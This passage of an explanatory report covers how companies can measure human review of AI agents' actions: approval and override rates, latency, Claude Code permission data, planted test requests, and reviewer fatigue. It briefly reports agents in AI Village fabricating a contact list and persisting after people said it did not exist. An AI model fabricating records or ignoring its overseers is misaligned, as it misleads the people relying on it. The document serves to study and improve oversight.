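For A this is 0.02 × 0.75 + 0.98 × 0.0102 = 0.025. The three unknowns in this calculation can't be worked out from the override rate alone, and a change in the rate is equally ambiguous. If the agents improve until only 1% of their proposals are bad, A's override rate falls to about 1.8% although A is working just as well. The rate also falls if A starts to miss more bad proposals. There is no healthy level to aim for either. A perfect reviewer would override exactly 2% of the original 400 actions, which is less than A or B does.

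In Yan's experiment the right answers were known, so the override rate can be compared with the errors people made. Another group, of 34 people, had to approve or deny all 18 actions. The published results imply that they denied about 27% of them, whereas someone who followed the assigned task exactly would have denied 39%. That gap understates their errors, because they approved 40% of the excessive actions but also denied about 6% of the necessary ones, which partly offset the effect on the override rate.

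The overall figure also obscures large differences between actions. Only 21% of the group let the assistant post publicly that the user was travelling, but 88% let it phone the airport to confirm a flight. The second figure probably doesn't show carelessness, because Yan classed any action the task had not called for as excessive, and many sensible people would welcome the phone call. A company that calculates catch rates from labelled cases will have the same problem, since reviewers and labellers may disagree about what should be stopped.

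An ordinary log does not record how many bad actions a reviewer was shown. To measure the catch rate, a company needs requests whose right answer it already knows, which planted tests provide.

### Waiting time and review time

Decision latency has two parts:

decision latency = (time opened − time requested) + (time decided − time opened).

The refund of 900 euros had a latency of 35 minutes: 33 minutes and 20 seconds of waiting and 1 minute and 40 seconds of review. A better screen for the reviewer could have saved the customer at most 1 minute and 40 seconds. If the request had instead waited 10 seconds and the review had taken 34 minutes, adding another reviewer would hardly have helped, and the company should have checked whether the evidence was hard to find or the case hard to judge.

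Averages describe latency badly because a few long delays dominate them. Suppose a reviewer decides 90 requests in one minute each, and 10 more arrive during lunch and take 40 minutes each. The average is 4.9 minutes, which is not close to any request's latency. The median, or middle value, is 1 minute. The 95th percentile, the value that 95% of requests do not exceed, is 40 minutes. Reporting both shows that most requests move quickly and some wait a long time. The company should calculate them separately for waiting and review, because the medians of the two parts do not generally add up to the median of the whole.

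Expired requests have no decision time, so leaving them out understates delays. If undecided requests expire after 30 minutes, no recorded latency can exceed 30 minutes, however long the backlog is. Reports of the 95th-percentile latency should therefore include the expiry rate.

Comparing review time with reading speed shows how much a reviewer could have read. At 238 words a minute, a typical speed for adults reading English silently, 100 words take about 25 seconds. The invented company's reviewer, with 72 seconds for each of 400 actions, could read about 285 words per action, with no time left to think about them. In Yan's experiment, the people who decided every action spent an average of 142 seconds on 18 decisions, or about 8 seconds each, which is enough to read about 30 words.

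If a reviewer approves a 100-word request in 3 seconds, they almost certainly didn't read all of it in that time, but the decision wasn't necessarily careless. The reviewer may have read the customer's email an hour earlier, when approving the plan, or may have seen the same harmless command forty times that day. People also read selectively. Of the 107 practitioners who answered the permission questions in the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 32% said they check which file a request names, and 25% said they focus on the command or title. When a request is to write to a file, the file's name may be most of what matters, although it won't show what the agent intends to write.

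A long review time is even weaker evidence. The reviewer may have opened the request and then answered the phone, or opened six requests in separate tabs and been timed on all of them at once. Someone who doesn't understand a command can look at it for two minutes and still approve it. Review times are more useful for choosing which decisions to look at again. A reasonable place to start would be high-risk actions approved in less time than it takes to read the essential facts. But if managers turn that minimum into a target, reviewers can meet it by waiting before they click.

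### Approvals in Claude Code

Anthropic has published more figures than most companies on how people respond to agents' requests, but such figures are hard to interpret. In March 2026 it reported that Claude Code users accept 93% of permission prompts, and in August it reported 97%. The refusal rate had therefore fallen from 7% to 3%.

Anthropic takes the 97% approval rate as a sign that many users click through by reflex, but grants that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands. The second point considerably weakens the first, because perfectly attentive users could produce an approval rate that high if no more than 3% of the commands deserved to be refused. Better evidence of inattention comes from Anthropic's experiment, in which paid testers missed most of the dangerous commands planted among their prompts, and from users' own reports. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues,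 which let respondents choose more than one answer, 48% said that they read requests carefully, 34% that they skim them and 21% that they approve by default. A third said that they had become less careful over time, which Salerno and colleagues suspect is an underestimate.

Users may also approve because the prompt gives them no basis for judging the action. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of incidents in which agents mishandled files. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, users had let actions run without prompting, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative, for example showing a short command to run a setup script but not what the script would do (a few reports involved both). A rested, careful user could approve that command as readily as a tired one. The reports cover only cases that went wrong, so they can't show how often approval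 leads to harm.

The rise from 93% to 97% is even harder to explain. Users may have grown more careless, but the models also improved during those months and may have proposed fewer commands worth refusing. The mix of prompts also changed as standing permissions spread. If a user receives 100 prompts, approves 90 requests to run tests, and refuses 3 of the other 10, the approval rate is 97%. Once the user creates a standing permission for the tests, only the other 10 prompts remain, and if the user again refuses 3, the approval rate drops to 70%. This effect should have lowered Anthropic's figure, so something else must have outweighed it, unless the two figures count different things. Explaining the rise would require a breakdown of both figures by user or type of command, which Anthropic does not provide.

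An approval rate also depends on whether it is calculated across all prompts or averaged across users. If one user approves 990 of 1,000 prompts and another approves 5 of 10, together they approve 98.5% of prompts, but the average of their individual rates is 74.5%. The rate across all prompts mostly reflects the habits of the users who receive the most prompts.

#### Plans and single permissions

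In Anthropic's August figures, users reject 39% of plans and 3% of single permission requests. Anthropic interprets the gap as greater scrutiny of plans. This may well be right, because plans arrive less often, are written in ordinary language, and come when the user is thinking about the task. But a plan also contains more to object to. If a user would refuse each step 3% of the time, independently of the others, 39% of 16-step plans would contain at least one objectionable step (1 − 0.97^16). The gap could therefore arise even if users examined each step of a plan no more closely than a single request.

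The steps in a real plan depend on one another, and few users assess a plan by adding up its parts. A user who rejects a plan often wants a better version of it, and may have turned on plan mode to have that discussion. Once they have settled the plan, they have less reason to refuse the commands that carry it out. Salerno and colleagues recommend that tools let users distinguish between refusing one action and ruling out a whole approach. If the log also recorded that distinction, a company could see whether its reviewers were correcting details or objecting to what the agents were trying to do.

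#### The growth of standing permissions

The approval rate covers only the prompts that users still receive. In June 2026, nearly half of command-line users had a rule that exempted some shell commands from prompts, according to Anthropic, and that share was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks. About 5% of users allowed every shell command, and another 43% had rules broad enough to amount to nearly the same thing. At some point, 62% of users had bypassed permissions altogether or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with permissions bypassed.

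The 62% includes people who clicked once, months ago, so it overstates how many work this way every day. The share of sessions, a quarter, is a better guide to current habits. Users began those sessions with no prompts to approve or refuse, so a company that tracked only its approval rate would miss these sessions.

Users may grant standing permission for a type of command because they have thought about it and trust the agent, or because they want the prompts to stop. The setting looks the same in both cases, so Salerno and colleagues warn tool makers against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference. One interviewee complained that having to click something every ten seconds defeated the point of working faster. However, 22% of survey respondents refused blanket permissions and preferred to be asked each time. A log that recorded when each standing permission began, and how many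 prompts the user had answered in the preceding hour, would help distinguish the two motives.

### Why experienced users interrupt more

People can also supervise an agent by letting it work and stepping in. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) compared Claude Code users by experience. Those with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and those with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns (a turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops), compared with 5% among users with about 10 sessions.

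Anthropic suggests that experienced users stop approving each step and instead watch the agent and intervene when necessary. This is plausible, but Anthropic also offers other explanations. New users approved each action partly because that was the default, and they may have taken time to discover the alternative. Experienced users may have attempted harder tasks, which need more human input regardless of how people supervise them.

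Experienced users may also interrupt a larger share of turns because an agent that doesn't stop for approval can run for longer, which leaves more time to interrupt it. If users have a 5% chance of interrupting a turn of a given length, and the length doubles while their habits stay the same, the chance rises to almost 10%. Measuring interruptions per hour of agent work would show whether experienced users step in more readily. Among Anthropic's own staff, human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. This fall doesn't contradict the rise among experienced customers, since the two figures cover different people and use different units.

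The two trends are also averages over everyone with a given amount of experience, so they do not show that the people who approve automatically are the ones who interrupt. In the extreme case, people who still approve each action could be doing all the interrupting, while those who approve automatically never look. A company with its own log can check this by comparing interruptions in sessions with and without automatic approval. People who stop using a product after ten sessions also drop out of the experienced group, so some of the change may reflect who stays rather than what people learn.

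Users also interrupt for reasons other than preventing a mistake. When Anthropic had its model Claude classify 500,000 interruptions, the most common reason, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction. In 17% of cases the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user had already received enough help. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* notes that even experienced users leave more than 90% of turns uninterrupted. But half of all turns last no more than about 45 seconds, so in many of them users hardly have time to notice a problem and stop it.

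Logs should record the pauses an agent initiates separately from other stops, because a user who picks the second of two approaches the agent offers has not overridden it. Claude Code paused most often to offer a choice between approaches (35% of its pauses) and only 11% of the time to get approval or confirmation.

### Overrides in hospitals

Hospitals have been counting responses to automated warnings for much longer, but they use the word "override" in nearly the reverse sense. If prescribing software warns that a drug may interact with another drug the patient takes, and the doctor prescribes it anyway, clinical researchers call that an override. This kind of override lets a person's action go ahead, whereas overriding an agent prevents or changes an action the software proposed. Someone who clicks through every prompt would therefore have an override rate of 100% as a doctor and 0% as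 a reviewer of agents.

*Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) reviewed 44 studies of drug interaction alerts and estimated that clinicians override 79.8% of them, with rates in individual studies between 55.4% and 95.7%. Overriding an alert means going ahead despite it, so this figure is more comparable to the 97% of permission prompts that Claude Code users approve than to the 3% they reject, and it doesn't show that doctors are more sceptical than those users. The comparison is still loose, because an alert signals a suspected danger and most permission prompts do not.

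A high override rate in this sense may reflect sound judgement if most of the alerts are irrelevant. In studies that examined whether overrides were appropriate, the share of alerts that clinicians overrode inappropriately ranged from 3.2% to over 90%. Most research does not examine this. Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, found that only 3 of 22 systematic reviews reported whether overrides were appropriate. Just one review gave a working definition of alert fatigue, and it used the number of alerts as a proxy. Researchers who use the override rate to measure fatigue are therefore relying on an unvalidated link.

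Ray and colleagues suggest comparing override rates across alert types. If people override every type about equally often, fatigue is a likely cause, since they seem to have stopped distinguishing between them. If the rates differ, people may be making judgements, good or bad, about each type. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* describes a hospital where the rates differed widely. The system intercepted the prescription after 96.9% of mandatory alerts, 54.2% of warnings and 1.0% of reminders. Mandatory alerts presumably left doctors little choice, so the first figure may reflect the software more than anyone's attention. The overall interception rate was 33%, which isn't close to the rate for any class. If the hospital had issued twice as many reminders, the overall rate would have fallen to about 24% without any doctor behaving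 differently. For this reason, an agent log also needs to record risk classes.

Even within one type of alert, the override rate can depend on which doctor receives it and which patient it concerns. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* covers warnings about common painkillers for patients whose genes make them break the drugs down slowly. Emergency doctors overrode 4% of these warnings, while doctors in family and internal medicine overrode 52%. This gap may reflect the patients' histories more than the doctors' weariness of alerts. Doctors overrode 60% of the warnings when the patient had a history with such drugs and only about 4% when the patient had none, and family doctors probably see many more patients who have taken these painkillers for years. The 4% rate in emergency care is also based on only three overrides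 out of 75 warnings.

Recording reasons for overrides can make an override rate easier to interpret, provided the options are informative. In *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert*, doctors overrode 59.6% of alerts about high blood pressure in patients with kidney disease. The most common reason was that they would repeat the measurement, followed by reviewing the patient's chart and discussing the matter with the patient. Most of these doctors had put off the decision rather than rejected the advice. The system counted "remind me next visit" separately, at 14.6%, although that seems little different from promising to measure again. O'Sullivan and colleagues found that common reasons such as "will monitor" reveal little about fatigue, and a busy person can pick one without having read the alert.

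Ray and colleagues propose defining alert fatigue as a significant and lasting fall in the rate of appropriate responses from an established baseline. For people who review agents' requests, the baseline would be the share they decided correctly when the review process was new. An approval log can supply the dates and decisions, but someone still has to establish which decisions were correct.

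## Testing whether reviewers catch bad actions

In a planted test, a company mixes a known bad action that can't take effect into the real requests and records whether the reviewer stops it. The share of planted actions that reviewers stop estimates their catch rate. Airports have tested security staff this way for many years.

### Fake weapons in real baggage

At many airports, the X-ray system occasionally adds a stored image of a gun, knife or bomb to the picture of a passenger's bag. This happens to between 1% and 4% of bags, according to *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025). A screener who suspects a prohibited item presses a button and learns at once whether the item was fake. If it was, the screener examines the same bag again without the added image. The fakes also give screeners practice, since real weapons are very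 rare in baggage and people are worse at finding things that seldom appear.

Buser and colleagues analysed 1.2 million of these tests, taken by 728 screeners at one European airport over four years. They compared the scores with results from covert tests, in which people working for the airport tried to carry real prohibited items through security. Screeners who scored one standard deviation higher on the fake items had nearly 50% higher odds of finding the real item in a covert test.

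Scores on fake images help to tell better screeners from worse ones, but they overstate how many real weapons screeners find. Screeners found 79% of the items in covert tests and a larger share of the fake ones. Some fakes are too easy to spot because they look artificial, and screeners at another airport considered about a third of the images unrealistic. Scores also rose over four years, either because the screeners improved or because they came to recognise the images.

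The airport data also lacked a false-stop rate, so a screener who was suspicious of every bag would have scored very well. The system counted the bags that screeners rejected, but many were rejected for things like oversized bottles of liquid, and the count did not separate these from false alarms.

### Building a test from agents' requests

The test needs errors that agents could plausibly make. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, recommends mixing invented failures, known bad outputs and replays of near misses into the approval requests. The customer-service company could reuse a duplicate refund from last year, or a request to delete the wrong customer's account because two names were similar. Past mistakes are realistic, but they include only those that somebody noticed, so the company should also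 invent some.

The company also has to decide the right answer before the test. For a past case, Reid and colleagues suggest having people judge it with ample time and resources, then comparing their verdict with what reviewers catch under a normal workload. Even careful judges may disagree. In Turan's set of 125 agent actions, the majority verdict of three simulated reviewers matched Turan's own label only 74% of the time. If the company's staff still can't agree on a case after discussing it, a reviewer who approves it has not clearly failed. If the company leaves such cases out, the test is easier than the job and its result applies only to clear errors.

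As with real requests, a missed error counts against the reviewer only if they could have found it. For each test, the company should therefore record whether the necessary evidence was on the screen, one click away or unavailable.

Approving a test request must not trigger a real payment. The safest method is to give each test a mark that the reviewer can't see and have the software that carries out actions refuse anything with that mark. The software also has to hide the reviewer's answer from other agents, or a subagent might treat the approval as real and write to a customer about a refund that doesn't exist. If a test replaces a real request, the real request goes back to the reviewer afterwards. The company should leave tests out of its override rate.

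Reviewers can be told that tests happen, but not when. If tests always came on Monday morning, they would only measure how well people review at that time. Random timing avoids this and lets the company compare results from early and late in a session.

Planting too many bad actions would also change the reviewer's job. On the invented day, 8 of 400 actions are bad. Adding 4 planted bad actions raises their share from 2% to about 3%, while adding 40 raises it to 11%. A reviewer who meets a bad action in every ninth request will probably look harder than one who meets one in fifty, so the test would overstate the catch rate on an ordinary day.

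Some of the planted requests should be acceptable ones that look bad. Turan's set contains 12 alarming but harmless commands, such as one that deletes a folder of downloaded code packages, which a programmer can reinstall. The company could plant a second refund to the same customer for a different order. A reviewer who refuses both this and the true duplicate has reacted to the repetition without checking the orders. Reviewers will wrongly stop more of these look-alikes than ordinary requests because look-alikes are harder to judge, so the share they stop will overstate the company's everyday false-stop rate. Measuring the everyday rate requires re-examining a sample of real decisions, including refusals.

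Reviewers who catch a test need to hear promptly that it was one, so they don't waste time investigating a fake request. But if they assume that every strange request is a test, they may refuse a real one without reporting that an agent has gone wrong. Buser and colleagues describe a similar risk at airports, where screeners may wrongly assume that a bag is safe once the system indicates that it contains no fake item. This is one reason Buser and colleagues recommend keeping covert tests as well.

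Mitchell and colleagues, who call planted errors "canaries", suggest that a reviewer who misses one could be given a break, a different task or retraining. They also warn that such monitoring is workplace surveillance, that employers may reuse the data to judge performance, and that reviewers may learn to score well without reviewing any better. *Human review*, guidance from the UK's data protection authority, the ICO, lists a similar test among the options for checking that human review is meaningful: "mystery shopping exercises" with deliberately misleading information.

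### Telling good from bad, and being ready to reject

A reviewer can catch more bad actions by getting better at recognising them or simply by refusing more requests. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people detect things under uncertainty, separates the two. Gaube and colleagues treat the monitoring of AI systems as a task of this kind. Sensitivity is the ability to tell bad actions from good ones. The criterion is how much evidence of a problem a reviewer requires before rejecting. Both can be calculated from the catch rate and the false-stop rate:

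sensitivity = z(catch rate) − z(false-stop rate),

criterion = −½ × [z(catch rate) + z(false-stop rate)].

Here z converts a share into a position on the normal curve, so z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. Sensitivity, usually written d′, is 0 for a reviewer who rejects good and bad actions equally often. A reviewer with a lower criterion rejects actions more readily.

Suppose two reviewers, Mira and Tom, take the same tests.

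| | Mira | Tom |
|---|---|---|
| Catch rate | 75% | 90% |
| False-stop rate | 5% | 15% |
| Sensitivity | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| Criterion | 0.49 | −0.12 |

Tom catches more bad actions than Mira but is no better at telling good actions from bad. Over the invented day, he would stop on average 1.2 more of the 8 bad actions than she would, and about 39 more of the 392 good ones. That is worthwhile only if letting a bad action run is more than about 33 times as bad as a needless stop. The company can get Mira to review more like Tom by telling her to refuse when in doubt, but to help her catch more without more false stops, it has to give her better evidence, more time or better training.

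The sensitivity calculation assumes that the evidence for good and bad actions follows two normal curves of equal width, which may not hold for refunds and letters. It also needs a correction when either rate is exactly 0% or 100%. For everyday use, a company can report the two rates side by side and calculate sensitivity when both have moved in the same direction.

*Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) shows that a catch rate alone can be misleading. Five language models checked recommendations, such as a French restaurant that had to offer good food and service within a budget. Each of the 19 tasks had a correct version and a version with a planted error, and a customer review exposing the error was always visible. The models caught at least 99% of the errors overall. But one model also rejected 58% of the correct recommendations, and this rose to 96% when they came with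 a detailed account of how the recommender had checked its work. Two others barely changed their behaviour. A test with only planted errors would have rated the first model almost perfect. The reviewers in this study were models, but such a test would have the same flaw with human reviewers.

The reverse mistake is to look only at whether good actions get through. In Yan's experiment, the results on that measure were much alike whether participants approved each action, set standing rules, or left the decisions to an automated reviewer: most of the necessary actions got through. But the group with standing rules let through far more of the excessive actions than people who decided each case, and about 15 percentage points more than the automated reviewer.

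### The experiment with 1,053 testers

Anthropic's August 2026 study is the largest to test people reviewing an AI agent's commands by planting a dangerous one. The company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study in a specially built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not which behaviour mattered. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt was replaced with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so approving it never caused anything dangerous to run.

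The testers stopped the command in 143 of 1,053 cases (13.6%). Claude Code's automated reviewer, which judged the same commands, stopped 937 (89%). Anthropic also reports that the automated reviewer stopped 800 commands that a person had approved, while people stopped only 6 that it had allowed. These figures imply that both stopped 137 commands (143 − 6, or 937 − 800) and that neither stopped 110 (1,053 − 137 − 800 − 6).

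| | Automated reviewer stopped it | Automated reviewer allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester stopped it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The table also shows that the testers would have added little as a second check. If either the testers or the automated reviewer could stop a command, together they would have stopped 943 (89.6%), compared with 89.0% for the automated reviewer alone. Testers caught about 15% of the commands that the automated reviewer stopped, but only 5% of those it missed. A company therefore can't estimate the value of a second reviewer by assuming that the two make mistakes independently. The commands that one reviewer misses may also be the hardest for the other to catch.

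People stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts, while the automated reviewer's rate stayed flat. The experiment is poorly suited to showing whether fatigue, habit or something else caused the decline. Each tester saw only one planted command, so the early and late figures come from different people, and Anthropic does not explain how it assigned the command's position. If the late group contained more people who click quickly, and so get through more prompts, their catch rate would be lower even if nobody's attention had declined. Several planted commands per person, at random positions, would have let Anthropic compare each tester's early and late performance.

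The 13.6% figure comes from more than a thousand testers, so its 95% confidence interval is fairly narrow, roughly 12% to 16%. Whether it applies to other reviewers is less certain. The testers were not working on their own code and had little to lose from a bad command, so they may have been less careful than a developer whose files are at stake. But they knew they were being evaluated, and the commands were clearly dangerous, both of which should have made the commands easier to catch.

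Anthropic also sells the product that did better, and used the result to justify making it the default. The gap between 13.6% and 89% is too large to dismiss for that reason, but Anthropic's commercial interest makes it important to know the false-stop rates, which it doesn't give for either side in this experiment. In its March tests, the automated reviewer stopped only 0.4% of harmless calls, so indiscriminate blocking is an unlikely explanation for the 89%. But that figure comes from an earlier version and different work, so it can't be combined with the 89% to calculate sensitivity.

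### Defects that pass the checks

Errors in finished work can be harder to find than a dangerous command, which is at least visible in the prompt. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, October 2026) tested how well people find such errors. In the study, 36 people with at least basic Python programming skills each completed six short tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In two more, it had a silent defect, which passed the checks that participants had to run before handing over the work. In the other two, it had a visible defect, which made those checks fail and produced a comment describing the problem. Participants knew that the checks covered only basic functions.

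Participants found and fixed 28 (39%) of the 71 silent defects with a recorded outcome. They readily identified the visible defects, but Dissanayake and colleagues give no comparable catch rate for these. Such a rate would mean little, because participants could not hand over the work until the checks passed.

The 39% is an average over very different defects. In one task, the code was supposed to merge overlapping classes in a timetable but also merged classes that merely followed one another, and only 1 of 12 participants fixed it. In another, the code failed to subtract refunds from a customer's total, and 9 of 12 fixed it. With six different defects, the average could easily have been 20% or 60%. Programming skill also mattered. Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects and advanced programmers 57%, though the groups had only six and seven people. Experience with AI agents made no detectable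 difference.

Participants' confidence barely tracked their performance. They rated their confidence 4 or 5 out of 5 for 34 (79%) of the 43 silent defects that remained in the code. Average confidence was only slightly higher when participants had fixed the defect, and seeing their results after the first three tasks did not noticeably improve their calibration. A company that asks its reviewers whether they are sure will therefore learn little about what they have missed.

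Participants' ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were somewhat more informative, at least when compared with each person's usual rating. Of the sixteen participants who fixed one silent defect and missed the other, ten said they had checked more thoroughly on the one they fixed, and only one said the opposite. The ratings did not help compare different people, since some people give higher ratings than others.

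Participants went beyond the required checks in 65 of the 71 cases, but often in ways that could not expose the defect, such as running the supplied example again or asking the agent to check its own work. In 35 cases they produced evidence that revealed the defect, for example by entering a charge and an equal refund and getting a total other than zero. In five of these they failed to see what the evidence meant, and in another four they recognised the defect but didn't fix it. If the reviewer's job were only to refuse bad work, those four would count as catches, and the catch rate would rise from 39% to 45%. Planted tests therefore need to define a catch to match the reviewer's job.

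The study also suggests that testing reviewers changes how they review. Participants fixed 28% of the silent defects in the first round and 51% in the second, after seeing their results. Their checks became better aimed but no more frequent. Practice may explain part of the improvement. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from just six people, so this is weak evidence at most, but it is a reason not to place planted tests right after an obvious failure, when reviewers may be unusually alert.

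The tasks were short and artificial, and all participants were 35 or younger. The 39% also isn't comparable to the 13.6% in Anthropic's experiment, because participants here spent several minutes on each piece of code and had to decide when it was finished, while Anthropic's testers answered a single prompt among many.

### How many tests are enough

Suppose a reviewer takes 30 planted tests and misses none. If their true miss rate were 10%, the chance of this would be 0.9^30, or about 4%. The result is just enough to make a 10% miss rate implausible at the usual 95% level, but a rate of 8% or 9% remains plausible. In general, after n tests without a miss, the highest plausible miss rate at that level is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n.

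| Tests without a miss | Highest plausible miss rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |

At four planted bad actions a day, the company needs eight working days to reach 30 tests and 75 to reach 300.

Results with some misses are no more precise than results with none. If a reviewer catches 15 of 20 bad actions, the measured catch rate is 75%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 51% to 91%. With 75 of 100, the range narrows to about 65% to 83%. Detecting a change takes even more tests. To have an 80% chance of noticing a fall in the catch rate from 75% to 60%, the company would need about 150 tests before the change and 150 after it.

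These calculations assume that each test is an independent sample of the kind of error the company cares about. Thirty versions of the same duplicate refund measure how well a reviewer spots duplicate refunds, but not how well they spot letters sent to the wrong people. To get separate assurance for refunds, deletions and letters, the company needs enough tests of each.

At airports, judging individual screeners takes far more tests than judging a group. Buser and colleagues measured reliability, the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between screeners rather than chance. A common minimum for comparing groups is 0.7, which took about 100 tests per screener while the images were hard enough. When scores have consequences for the screener, the recommended minimum is 0.8, and ideally reliability should exceed 0.9. Reaching 0.8 took an average of 214 tests, and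 reaching 0.9 took 481. These numbers rose over the years because most screeners began to score near the top, which left few real differences to measure. In the last half-year studied, a reliability of 0.9 would have required 728 tests, more than any screener had taken.

Most companies will therefore learn more from planted tests about their review process than about any one reviewer. They can pool results across reviewers to find out whether a new screen or a shorter queue has helped. A single miss is weak evidence against a reviewer, since even someone who catches 90% of bad actions misses one in ten. It may justify offering the reviewer a break, which does little harm if the miss was bad luck, but not a disciplinary note.

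### Errors that appear only in combination

Tests that plant one bad request at a time can't show whether anyone would notice two requests that are each acceptable alone but wrong together. Reid and colleagues recommend testing the assembled system in conditions close to real use. They suggest introducing faults where agents pass work to one another, such as a corrupted result or two contradictory answers, and then measuring whether the system contains the fault, recovers from it or makes it worse.

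One of their examples shows how such an error can grow. AI Village is a public experiment in which agents from several companies share files and a group chat. In mid-2025, an agent there running OpenAI's o3 model invented a list of 93 contacts. When it asked another agent to look up the list, that agent created an empty file with a matching name, and the others took the file as proof that the list existed. Four agents spent four days looking for the list, although people repeatedly told them it did not exist. A reviewer asked to approve the empty file would have had no reason to refuse.

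To test for this, the customer-service company could run a copy of its system on old cases, with all outside actions disabled. It might change one subagent's result so that a complaint counts as rejected, while another subagent still treats it as accepted and prepares a refund. The other agents then continue with the results they received, and requests reach the reviewers at the usual checkpoints. The reviewers catch the error if someone stops the refund or the refusal letter, or reports the conflict, before both would have taken effect. This test also needs harmless look-alikes, such as a refund and a refusal letter to the same customer about two different complaints.

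The results must separate the faults reviewers missed from those they could not have seen. Suppose the company introduces 40 such faults, and other agents correct 10 of them before anyone reviews the work. Of the remaining 30, 18 reach a reviewer who can see both halves of the contradiction, and 12 reach reviewers only as separate requests. If reviewers stop 12 of the 18 and none of the rest, they catch 67% of the faults they could have noticed, but only 40% of those that got past the agents. Catching all 18 would raise the second figure only to 60%. To do better, the company would have to bring the separate requests together at a checkpoint on the combined output.

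Each fault needs several test runs because agents may handle the same situation differently each time. Some faults also take many steps to develop, so a test that ends after the first handoff can miss them. Reviewers who know they are working in a copy of the system may be more careful than usual. The company can reduce this problem by replaying some of the recorded requests in the ordinary queue, at random times and with every action disabled, as in a test with a single request. It has to include both halves of any contradiction it wants reviewers to find, along with the records they would normally consult.

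Reid and colleagues also propose testing how well reviewers understand the work as a whole. The company picks a finished job and asks a reviewer to reconstruct what happened, why, on what evidence, and where someone could have stepped in. It compares the answer with the full log and records the time taken, the handoffs missed and the reviewer's confidence. A reviewer who correctly approved every request in the job may still be unable to explain how a customer came to receive both a refund and a refusal.

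## Whether fatigue and workload make review worse

The word "fatigue" covers several processes with different causes, and a manager will probably use it whenever reviewers miss more bad actions late in the day. A remedy for one of these processes may do nothing for another. A break can help someone who has watched a screen for too long, but it won't help someone who misses errors because they are rare or who no longer knows how to do the agents' work.

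### Watching for a long time

In 1943 the British air force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to find out why its radar operators were missing German submarines, according to *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*. Mackworth had people watch a blank dial for two hours. Its single hand moved one step each second, but twelve times every half hour it jumped two steps, and the watcher had to press a key. People missed about 16% of the double jumps in the first half hour and about 26% in the second, and their performance declined little after that.

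Psychologists call this loss the vigilance decrement. If it affects a company's reviewers, their catch rate should fall with time on the task, even when they have had few requests, and recover after a break. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) reports that Mackworth could reduce or remove the decrement with a telephone call, a half-hour rest or feedback on performance, but that urging people to pay attention had no effect.

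Researchers have argued since the 1960s about what declines. In some experiments watchers lost sensitivity, while in others they only adopted a stricter criterion. Klein and Feltmate add that watchers may simply stop looking for a while. During such a lapse they report nothing, true or false, so their scores look like a mixture of lower sensitivity and a stricter criterion. If a company's catch rate and false-stop rate both fall over a shift, the company therefore can't tell from those rates whether its reviewers have become more hesitant to refuse requests or have stopped reading some of them.

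Mackworth's double jump lasted only a moment, but an approval request stays on the screen until someone answers it. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* draws the same distinction for radiologists, who can look at an image for as long as they like. The vigilance findings therefore apply best to a person on the loop and are a weaker basis for predicting how someone will answer requests.

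### Answering the same prompt again

Habituation means responding less to something that keeps recurring without consequence. If it explains missed errors, reviewers should catch a smaller share of errors as they answer more similar prompts, even within twenty minutes, and a larger share again when a prompt looks different.

In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (2017), Jessica Ancker and colleagues compared habituation with overload, using three and a half years of clinical alert records for 112 primary-care clinicians. About a third of the clinical reminders they received repeated an earlier one about the same patient in the same year. Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a reminder with each additional reminder in the same visit, and 10% less likely with each five-percentage-point increase in the share of repeats. The number of patients a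 clinician saw made no detectable difference.

Clinicians may accept repeated reminders less often because they have already considered them, rather than because of habituation. A clinician who decided against a reminder in March has little reason to accept the same one in April. If exposure alone made people tune out prompts, acceptance of a newly introduced reminder should start high and decline over the months. Ancker and colleagues looked for this pattern and did not find it. Their study is good evidence that clinicians respond less to crowded and repetitive alerts, but only weak evidence that exposure alone is the cause.

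Approvals of an agent's routine commands are ambiguous in the same way. The only way to tell whether a developer is still reading the requests is to plant a harmful one that looks like the others.

### Errors that seldom appear

In a laboratory simulation of baggage screening, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues varied how often bags contained a target. People missed 7% of targets when half the bags contained one and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. The images were no harder to read when targets were rare.

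People who search for something rare learn that "nothing here" is almost always the right answer. They then want more evidence before they report a target, and they give up the search sooner. According to *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, they also look at fewer of the objects in each image. Part of the effect may come from a habit of pressing the "absent" button, which can make people answer before they have finished looking (*Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*). Trained radiologists and airport screeners show the effect too, so experience does not protect against it.

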